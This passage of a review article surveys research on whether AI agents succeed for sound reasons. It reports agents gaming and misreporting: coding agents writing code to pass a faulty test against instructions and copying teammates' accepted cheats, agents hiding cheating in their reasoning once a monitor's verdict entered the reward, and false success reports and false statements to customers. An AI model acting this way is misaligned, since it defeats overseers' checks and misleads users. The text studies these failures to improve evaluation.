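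Language models' poor performance as judges may also have affected the count of corrupt successes in the airline and the shop. GPT-5 may have judged better there because its questions were narrower, such as whether a quoted price matched the log. But if confident wording misled it too, the true share of successes with a violation would be higher than the reported 27% to 78%.

### Coding runs compared with other passing runs

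In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix bugs in open-source software. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where a fix passes if the software then passes a set of tests. They classified 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes", meaning the agent reached a passing fix through what they consider a weak process. Across eight models on 47 tasks, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

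Their program, AgentLens, scores a run in four stages.

1. It labels each step as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change, or bookkeeping.
2. It merges other passing runs on the same task into a branching map of known routes to a fix.
3. It gives the run a score out of 100. A run gains points for covering more of the map, following a similar order of work and moving forward without repeated backtracking.
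4. It classifies a passing run as lucky if the score is below 47 and as ideal if it is 70 or more.

This measure of process depends partly on outcomes. The map contains only runs that passed. The cutoff of 47 comes from a related score, whose weights Sahoo and colleagues had tuned on other runs to separate passes from failures. The score they used to classify runs has different weights and adds 10 points to every run that passed. They do not explain why the same cutoff should suit it.

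AgentLens therefore largely measures how closely a run resembles other runs that passed. If most passing runs on a task skipped an important check, skipping it would look normal. An agent that found a better but unusual fix would lose points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that 15 of the 122 lucky passes were valid fixes that did not match the map. Without them, the lucky-pass rate is 9.4%. They also found that lucky passes could end up in the maps. When they rebuilt the maps, the overall rate was 8.3%, and it rose to 9.2% when they kept lucky passes out. The rate is fairly stable, but every version uses passing runs as the standard.

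The lucky passes fall into five types, which differ in what they imply about the basis for the fix.

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | Mostly waste |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 | Unsound basis, if the fix really was partial |
| Short edit that the agent never checked | 19 | Missing evidence that the fix worked |
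| Valid fix by an unusual route | 15 | None |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | Waste |

In one of the long runs, GPT-4.1 used 100 steps and 2.6 million tokens (short pieces of text) to make a one-line fix. It had tested the fix successfully by step 43, then reread the same folders for the last 57 steps. Those steps cost money but did not make the fix less sound. The 19 unchecked edits are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 of them, usually after only a few steps, and it may have understood the code well enough to have good grounds for each one.

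Partial fixes and unchecked edits account for 60 runs, about 5% of all the passing runs. This is a better estimate than 10.7% of the share of runs that may have had an unsound basis, but it is still rough. The true share could be higher, because some of the 42 agents that kept trying until something worked may also have had little reason to think their final fix was right. It could also be lower, because a program assigned the types, and Sahoo and colleagues do not report running extra tests to confirm that the 41 fixes were partial.

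Some passing runs may not have fixed anything. Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on one task in which the agent never edited the software's code. One agent only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and the other only searched and read files. A failing test should not start passing unless the code changes, so either an edit is missing from the logs or the tests can pass without one. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

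### Changing the answer that an agent finds

A log can show that an agent opened a document containing the answer, but the agent might have succeeded without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether the document mattered by changing its contents. They use the term "success provenance" for the question of whether an agent succeeded with the information it was meant to have or because it came across the answer during the test.

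Their benchmark, AcquaBench, uses 135 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. An agent searches the passages and answers each question under three conditions:

- **CLEAN:** the agent has only the original passages.
- **GOLD:** one passage also contains a sentence that states the correct answer.
- **SHAM:** the same passage contains the same sentence, but with a wrong answer of a similar type and length where possible.

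One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. In the CLEAN condition, Llama-3.1-8B answered incorrectly with three names, including Resnais. In the GOLD condition, its input named Alain Robbe-Grillet as the screenwriter, and it answered correctly. In the SHAM condition, the input named "Oldham County" instead, and the model gave that as its answer.

Comparing GOLD with CLEAN is not enough to show that the supplied answer caused the success, because the added sentence also repeats words from the question. Those words might help the agent find a useful passage whatever answer the sentence contains. The SHAM sentence would help in the same way, so if scores rose equally under GOLD and SHAM, the correct answer could not be the reason.

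The table gives the share of correct answers in 540 runs per condition. Each model answered the 135 questions through four versions of the search tool, which all drew on the same passages. The last column uses unrounded scores.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
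| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

All three models succeeded more often when the supplied answer was correct than when it was wrong. But the differences in the last column combine the gain from a correct answer with the loss from a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer raised the score by about 18 points and the wrong answer lowered it by about 8.

The SHAM condition shows how well-chosen cases can distinguish between two bases for a decision that have the same record of success. An agent that works out the answer from the passages and one that copies the added sentence will both be right in the GOLD condition, but only the first will be right in the SHAM condition.

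Supplying answers also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B was 5.0 points better than Qwen2.5-14B in the CLEAN condition but 0.6 points worse in the GOLD condition, because the smaller model gained more from the supplied answers. The 95% interval for the GOLD difference runs from −5.2 to 4.1, so Luo and Peng do not claim that the smaller model overtook the larger one. Still, someone comparing only their GOLD scores would have seen no reason to pay for the larger model.

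An auditor might try to catch such cases by searching logs for a document that contains both the question's key words and the agent's answer. Luo and Peng built such a detector, and it worked well when a single sentence stated the answer, with AUCs above 0.9. They then split the answer across two documents. For one question, a film's dedication to "Key-fbbab9ed" was in one document, and the key's meaning, Sam Phillips, was in another. The models still succeeded more often when the documents gave the correct answer, by 11.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, but the detector's estimated AUCs fell below 0.5. These estimates are imprecise because this version had only 36 questions.

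All three models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so newer agents might be more or less likely to accept a planted answer. The method for writing the sentences favoured questions with short answers. Because Luo and Peng planted every answer themselves, their results do not show how often agents come across answers in ordinary tests.

### Unsound bases, waste and poor communication

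The four studies count different things as a bad process, so their percentages are not estimates of the same problem.

| Study | What counts against a run | Findings about an unsound basis | Findings about waste or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A broken rule, a false statement or a disregarded request | Forbidden actions and charges without consent | Wrong facts about a correct booking, unanswered questions |
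| Advani | A claim of success after a failure | None directly | False reports of the outcome |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Little resemblance to other passing runs | Possible partial fixes and unchecked edits | Repeated attempts and needless exploration |
| Luo and Peng | Dependence on a supplied answer | Answers taken from a planted sentence | None |

Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 airline runs and found 178 violations. Only 50 were breaches of policy compliance, which concern what the agent did. Most of the others were false statements about the rules, the data or the agent's own actions. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the flight he had asked for but gave him the wrong departure time, which could have left him waiting six hours at the airport.

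False statements can still be evidence of an unsound basis. If an agent refuses a refund and cites a rule that doesn't exist, it may have refused because of that rule, even if a real rule also forbids the refund. The log would look the same if the agent had applied the real rule and described it badly. An auditor could test which explanation is right by changing the real rule and running the case again, much as Luo and Peng changed the supplied answer.

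Whether a supplied answer is a sound basis for an agent's response depends on what people want to know. Someone who only wants a screenwriter's name has no reason to object if the agent finds it in a reliable document. A researcher testing whether the agent can combine facts from several passages does have a reason, because the agent never had to combine them. But a model that names a county as the author of a screenplay has failed to reject a sentence that makes no sense, which is a poor basis for an answer in either case.

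## Experiments on AI systems that learn from outcomes

An agent that copies a planted answer gets one question right for a bad reason. If developers reward that success, the agent may copy answers more often. Outcomes can also influence later decisions through an agent's memory of past results or a record of results that several agents share.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like those with the highest rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, whereas in process supervision people or another model score the steps that lead to it.

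In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding a model for its final answers with supervising its reasoning steps. Outcome rewards were an efficient way to get correct final answers because they needed few labels. Getting sound steps as well required process supervision or something that approximated it. They generally recommend outcome rewards where people have a reliable and complete way to evaluate results, and process supervision elsewhere. A program that checks the final answer may be enough if people only want the answer, but in teaching the steps matter too. The lender's repayment rate is not a complete evaluation, because the lender also owes refused applicants accurate reasons.

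A common training method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. Leaving out a small constant, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give this formula for how strongly it reinforces attempt i, whose reward is r_i:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets two answers right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, normalizing the rewards across the eight attempts gives each right attempt a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces both right attempts equally, though one may contain a valid derivation and the other two errors that cancel out.

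Ye and colleagues also work out what the average reward measures. Let α be the chance that the model reasons validly, and ε the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right answer. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, the average reward is:

α + ε(1 − α)

If 60% of the reasoning is valid (α) and flawed reasoning succeeds 10% of the time (ε), the average reward is 0.64. Training could raise it to 0.74 either by increasing the share of valid reasoning to about 71% or by increasing the success rate of flawed reasoning to 35%. Developers who saw only the reward could not tell which had happened.

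The same formula supports a defence of outcome rewards. As long as ε is below 1, valid reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, so training reinforces it more often. Ye and colleagues' own figures fit this. Anthropic's Claude, which they used as a judge, classified the reasoning behind about 26% of a model's right answers as flawed before reinforcement learning, and 8% after training on outcomes alone. The two samples came from different problems, so the difference does not measure the effect of training exactly, but it counts against the idea that outcome rewards generally make reasoning worse.

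### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an account of how the model reached the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether training on outcomes makes this interpretation more reliable.

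Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer at once, and see how likely it is to give the answer it gave in the end:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probabilities differ and equals 0 when they are the same.

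Suppose the reasoning is 100 tokens long. If the answer has a probability of 5% for the first 60 tokens and 95% after that, CIR is about 0.43, using base-2 logarithms. If the probability is instead 90% for the first 60 tokens, meaning the model had nearly determined its answer before it wrote anything, CIR is about 0.004.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether somebody else could get the answer from the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give what remains to a second model, once with the question and once without it:

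SR = 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times, and 0 if not

This is a lenient test, since reasoning can pass it with steps missing. A low average therefore means that the text is very vague.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry problems, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. Outcome rewards improved accuracy, but CIR fell in 19 tasks and SR in 17. In 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means the answer barely depended on the reasoning.

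They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training it to reason. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 percentage points more accurate.

Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues think the model could solve many of the other puzzles without written reasoning, so the reward created no incentive to use it.

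These results show that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence of a link between reasoning and answer. They do not show that outcome rewards usually break that link, because CIR did not fall in 21 of the tasks. An answer can also have a sound basis when CIR is low. For example, a network may manipulate a matrix correctly in its internal calculations and then write a vague paragraph about it, from which an auditor could not learn the basis for the answer.

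Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model, before outcome training, on worked explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR were both near zero. Without this step, outcome training ended with a CIR of about 0.05, an SR below 0.1 and an accuracy of about 30%. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Larger sets also raised accuracy, to between 50% and 63%.

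The other remedy needs no explanations from a stronger model. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + SR, or reward = outcome reward + CIR

Either addition generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could have raised its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also deleted paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained. All the models had seven billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, so the counts of 19 and 17 may not hold for larger ones.

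Research on other models also gives reasons to doubt written reasoning. Ye and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that it can rationalise a wrong answer without mentioning the feature of the prompt that biased the answer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect coding agents' cheating by reading their reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Rewarding a model when its answer depends on its reasoning therefore seems safer than penalising it for what the reasoning reveals.

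### Right answers from wrong steps

Written reasoning can also be plainly wrong and still end in the right answer, much as some coding agents reach a passing fix through a weak process. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on outcomes and sorted 131 faults in such solutions into six kinds.

| Kind of fault | Cases | Example |
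|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing a rule on 1, 2 and 3, then stating that it holds for every number, which happens to be true |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead to it |
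| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible one is |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value |

A miracle step is more serious than a sign error that later cancels out, because the sign error is a small mistake in a mostly sound argument, whereas the miracle step leaves no argument for the answer.

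To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. On four sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems, these included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems. That is far better than guessing. One of the sets is from AIME, a US competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time.

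The figure was 83% for problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% for those that had produced the other faults. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers before this training, so it could jump to a remembered answer when its derivation failed, and the outcome reward then reinforced the jump. They accept that the evidence is only a correlation. It also comes from a small number of miracle steps, and the model may have worked out some answers internally rather than memorised them.

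The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with marks for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, trained on Gemini's marks, scored each solution from 0 to 10. To compare the two rewards, the researchers gave each trained model up to 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. By this measure, the model trained with the outcome reward solved 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with the marking schemes solved 62.6%.

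Counting right answers alone, the share of problems solved also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so the gain was more than better presentation. In a wider comparison, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute that rise to longer solutions, which have more steps where mistakes can occur. The model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, though, so the 62.6% describes what it can sometimes do, not how often one of its answers is sound.

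Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks for training and judged the results. People who checked its verdicts found them mostly accurate and no more lenient toward the newly trained model. But Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a marking scheme from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

They also gave stronger models 32 problems that their own model had only ever got right through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both models are now more than a year old, and the choice of problems makes these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use.

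In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same fault outside competition mathematics. Their experts judged that 17% of models' responses to college-level science and engineering problems reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The researchers deliberately kept hard-to-check responses in the benchmark, so the rate in ordinary responses may be lower.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only when its answer was right and its derivation was sound. On three sets of competition problems, it scored between 7 and 9 percentage points higher than a model trained on outcomes alone. The benefit was larger when the model supplying the reward was better at spotting flawed derivations.

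### Process scores that models exploit

Process supervision can also fail. Ye and colleagues trained a model on the outcome reward plus the average score from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy ended up lower than with the outcome reward alone. Solutions grew steadily longer and more repetitive, which suggests that the model being trained had learned to raise its average score by adding easy steps.

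A fluent mistake can earn a high process score without any padding. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that had to find the largest possible value of this expression for positive numbers:

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

The correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its argument was orderly, used plausible inequalities, and received a process score of 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for wrong attempts at that problem.

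To correct this, they subtract the average score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score, which leaves this one with a bonus of only 0.093. Process scores can then rank wrong attempts against each other but cannot reward them as a group. Ye and colleagues instead kept process scores out of the reward and used them only to choose which attempts to train on, for example by dropping right answers with poorly scored steps. This also reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, but only from 8% to 6%.

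In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on school arithmetic problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. It produced more right answers than the outcome reward, but worse reasoning. In a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was logically well formed in only 22% of cases, compared with 40% under the outcome reward and 56% before any training. (The paper's abstract states that process rewards gave more valid steps, but the results table shows the reverse.) A mixture of nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward reached 60%. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they show how a reward for individual steps can fail to reward a coherent argument.

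The table gives accuracy in each study. Since the problems differ, the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Use of process scores | Model | Outcome reward alone | With process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: added to the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Ye and colleagues: added to the reward | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% |
| Ye and colleagues: used to choose attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 51.7% |
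| Ye and colleagues: used to choose attempts | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 25.4% |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues: added after subtracting the average | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| Palandye and colleagues: used instead of the outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.8% | 63.7% |

Whether accuracy improves seems to depend largely on whether good-looking steps can make up for a wrong answer. Accuracy fell when Ye and colleagues added the scores for the steps and the answer directly, which let good-looking steps offset a wrong answer. It rose in the designs of Wang and of Rezaei Ravari, which allowed little or no offsetting. The arithmetic experiment is an exception, perhaps because a step had to match a known calculation and fluent prose was not rewarded. The evidence therefore mostly supports checking the process as well as the outcome, rather than the process alone.

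### Scores in an agent's memory

An agent can also learn from outcomes without anyone retraining its model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists past events, facts, users' preferences and skills among the things they store. An agent might save the task, action and score from each attempt. Software then turns these records into a summary or a searchable store, which the agent consults before it acts again.

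Suppose an agent's log shows that strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1, and the agent now chooses A. It may have followed the scores, taken the first entry in the list, or preferred the name "A". Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, separate such possibilities by altering the log in four ways and running the agent again:

- **Outcome reassignment** swaps the scores, so that A has 0.1 and B has 0.9.
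- **Pair transport** moves each strategy and its score together to a different place in the list.
- **Consistent renaming** changes the names in both the log and the menu of options.
- **Key-slot reassignment** moves the names but leaves the scores where they are.

The table shows which of the original strategies the agent would choose under each rule. For the renaming, A and B exchange names.

| Log | Follows the scores | Takes the first entry | Prefers the name "A" |
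|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A |
| Outcome reassignment | B | A | A |
| Pair transport | A | B | A |
| Consistent renaming | A | A | B |
| Key-slot reassignment | B | B | A |

All three rules make the same choice on the original log, but the altered logs tell them apart.

Xu and colleagues then built pairs of memory systems that learned to pick the option with the best total score. One system added up each option's scores, and the other read the records in order, updating its state after each one. In five such pairs, both systems made identical choices on the original logs and with an empty memory. When the researchers reordered the records without altering their contents, the adding system never changed its choice, but the other changed between 54% and 80% of its choices. Both systems would have scored the same on a test of accuracy on the original logs, although one depended on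 the order of the records, which should not have mattered.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test. When it chose between four ways of collecting data, moving intact records did not affect its choices, which always matched the option with the highest average score in the log. Swapping the scores changed about 80% of its choices. This is sensible, but it means the agent depends on the log being right.

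To measure the effect of a false log, Xu and colleagues gave Astra a log of eight past trials of machine-learning set-ups and let it run three new experiments before submitting a final choice. When the log showed the true scores, Astra's submissions averaged 0.618 on a hidden test. When the scores were reassigned, the average fell to 0.359, even though the three new experiments gave true results. A simple program that tried three set-ups at random and submitted the best one on record scored 0.610 with the true log, slightly below Astra, and 0.443 with the false one, well above it.

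In another experiment, Astra fixed software bugs by choosing among 12 patches, using a log of four earlier attempts. Reassigning the logged scores changed its first choice in about 60% of runs but its final choice in only 17%, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. Astra could test patches as it went, which probably explains why it usually recovered.

Xu and colleagues altered the scores on purpose, so these losses do not show how often real logs mislead agents. But a score can be misleading without tampering. If an agent saves a corrupt success from an airline conversation with a score of 1, it cannot tell from the score that it should not do the same again. Ding and colleagues warn of a related risk, that an agent may turn one successful run into a stored skill and use it in a situation it no longer fits. They do not present this as an experimental finding.

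### Memory from after the test date

A system's memory can also make tests of it misleading. Researchers often replay old requests to estimate how well a search system would have done in the past. They freeze the document collection at the right date, but may give the system a memory built from the whole log, including later requests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this hindsight leakage in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*.

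They measured the leak by running each request with no memory, with a memory of earlier requests only, and with a memory that also included later ones. The documents, the search method and the number of memory entries the system could use stayed the same. The score was recall, the share of relevant tables and passages that appeared in the top 100 results.

In all 12 combinations of document collection, order of requests and search method, later memories raised recall, by between 2.62 and 5.24 percentage points. Yet the memory was harmful. With earlier requests only, as in real use, recall was 7 to 14 points lower than with no memory at all. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much of this harm the leak hid:

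hidden share of harm = (F − P) / |P − S|

S is the score with no memory, P the score with past memory and F the score with future memory included. If S is 70%, P is 60% and F is 64%, the leak hides 40% of the harm. In the experiments, it hid between 33% and 48% of the harm.

Leakage also occurred with a useful memory, which Zhou and colleagues simulated by recording which results earlier users had found relevant. Past memories improved recall by 5 to 19 points, and later memories appeared to add another 4 to 10. Leakage could therefore lead a developer to keep a memory that should be removed or to expect too much from a useful one.

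The harmful memory was deliberately simple and most of the request sequences were artificial, so the size of the effect will differ in other systems. The effect also appeared, at 2.7 points, when the researchers used real requests in their original order. They propose recording when each memory entry became available and rejecting any test in which the system used an entry that became available after the request. A lender would need the same rule to test an agent on last January's applications. If the agent's memory included what the lender learned in February, the test would overstate what the agent could have known in January.

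### Cheating copied from accepted work

Agents that work in teams can learn from each other's outcomes as well as their own. Vaid ran 17 experiments on whether one agent's successful cheat leads others to cheat. The tasks were programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected output.

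Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions. Software marked each submission in the file as accepted if its code passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

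The jump from 7% to 94% has more than one cause. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence and an empty file, 44% cheated. The agents in teams also chose whether to cheat, so those that saw a cheat may have been working on problems that made cheating easier. Vaid got a cleaner estimate of the effect of seeing a cheat by controlling what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. For two other OpenAI models, the rate rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%.

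Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that an agent can see a rewarded cheat without copying it, but not that Anthropic's models generally avoid copying cheats. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Marking the cheat as rejected helped less than one might expect. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

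| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it then cheated.

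Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters and why they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Because such reasoning can be false, Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label. Agents can also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why many copied it even when it was marked as rejected. If the first explanation is right, a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The second would call for removing rejected cheats from the shared file as well, which Vaid has not yet tested.

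An experiment by Vaid bears on the danger that agents repeat their own stored successes. Agents were shown the same accepted cheat as either a teammate's work or their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 (86%) copied it when it was presented as their own. This is direct evidence that an agent will reuse a bad method because it is recorded as having worked, at least on a problem that no honest method would solve.

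Whether the habit lasts is less certain. When agents started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent being able to see the earlier conversation.

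Vaid also placed single cheats in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat did not always spread.

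Similar behaviour has appeared outside planned experiments, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may only have reinforced what they were already doing. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat, but used tasks that no agent could pass honestly. It is still unknown how readily agents copy a cheat when an honest solution would also succeed.

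## Studies of prediction systems already in use

In Vaid's experiments, every correct solution failed the faulty test, so any agent that passed it must have cheated. People who use prediction systems in hospitals or on roads cannot be so certain. They see a record of outcomes and have to find out for themselves what the predictions were based on.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues,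 2015) explains why.

Another model in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

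Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients would have received the same care, so counting asthma as protective would have improved a network's score. The doctors recognised the danger because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

The researchers could have corrected the networks' treatment of asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project instead used a logistic regression model. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

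Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is hard to interpret. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this from the model.

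Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on the decision the model is used for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer setting premiums wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

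### Health-care costs as a stand-in for need

A system can also accurately predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and cost understated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

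Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have seen little wrong. The researchers found the problem because they also had records of the same patients' illnesses. This partly supports judging systems by outcomes, since the illness records were outcomes too. But measuring an outcome can reveal only the faults that affect it, so the hospital had to choose the right outcome to measure.

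### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has no real connection with it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found it in models that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately. These were research models of a kind that other teams had published, not products that hospitals were using.

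Developers had often used X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A model could therefore get the right answer by recognising the collection, without finding any sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues used software that highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and other software that alters an image until the prediction changes. They found that the models relied partly on text markings near the edges of the X-rays and on how patients were positioned. The models did much worse on images from other hospitals.

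Developers often test a model at a new hospital to catch such problems. DeGrave and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because the shortcut may work there too. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand, a model that recognises images from portable machines could appear to detect severe illness in every hospital that tests it.
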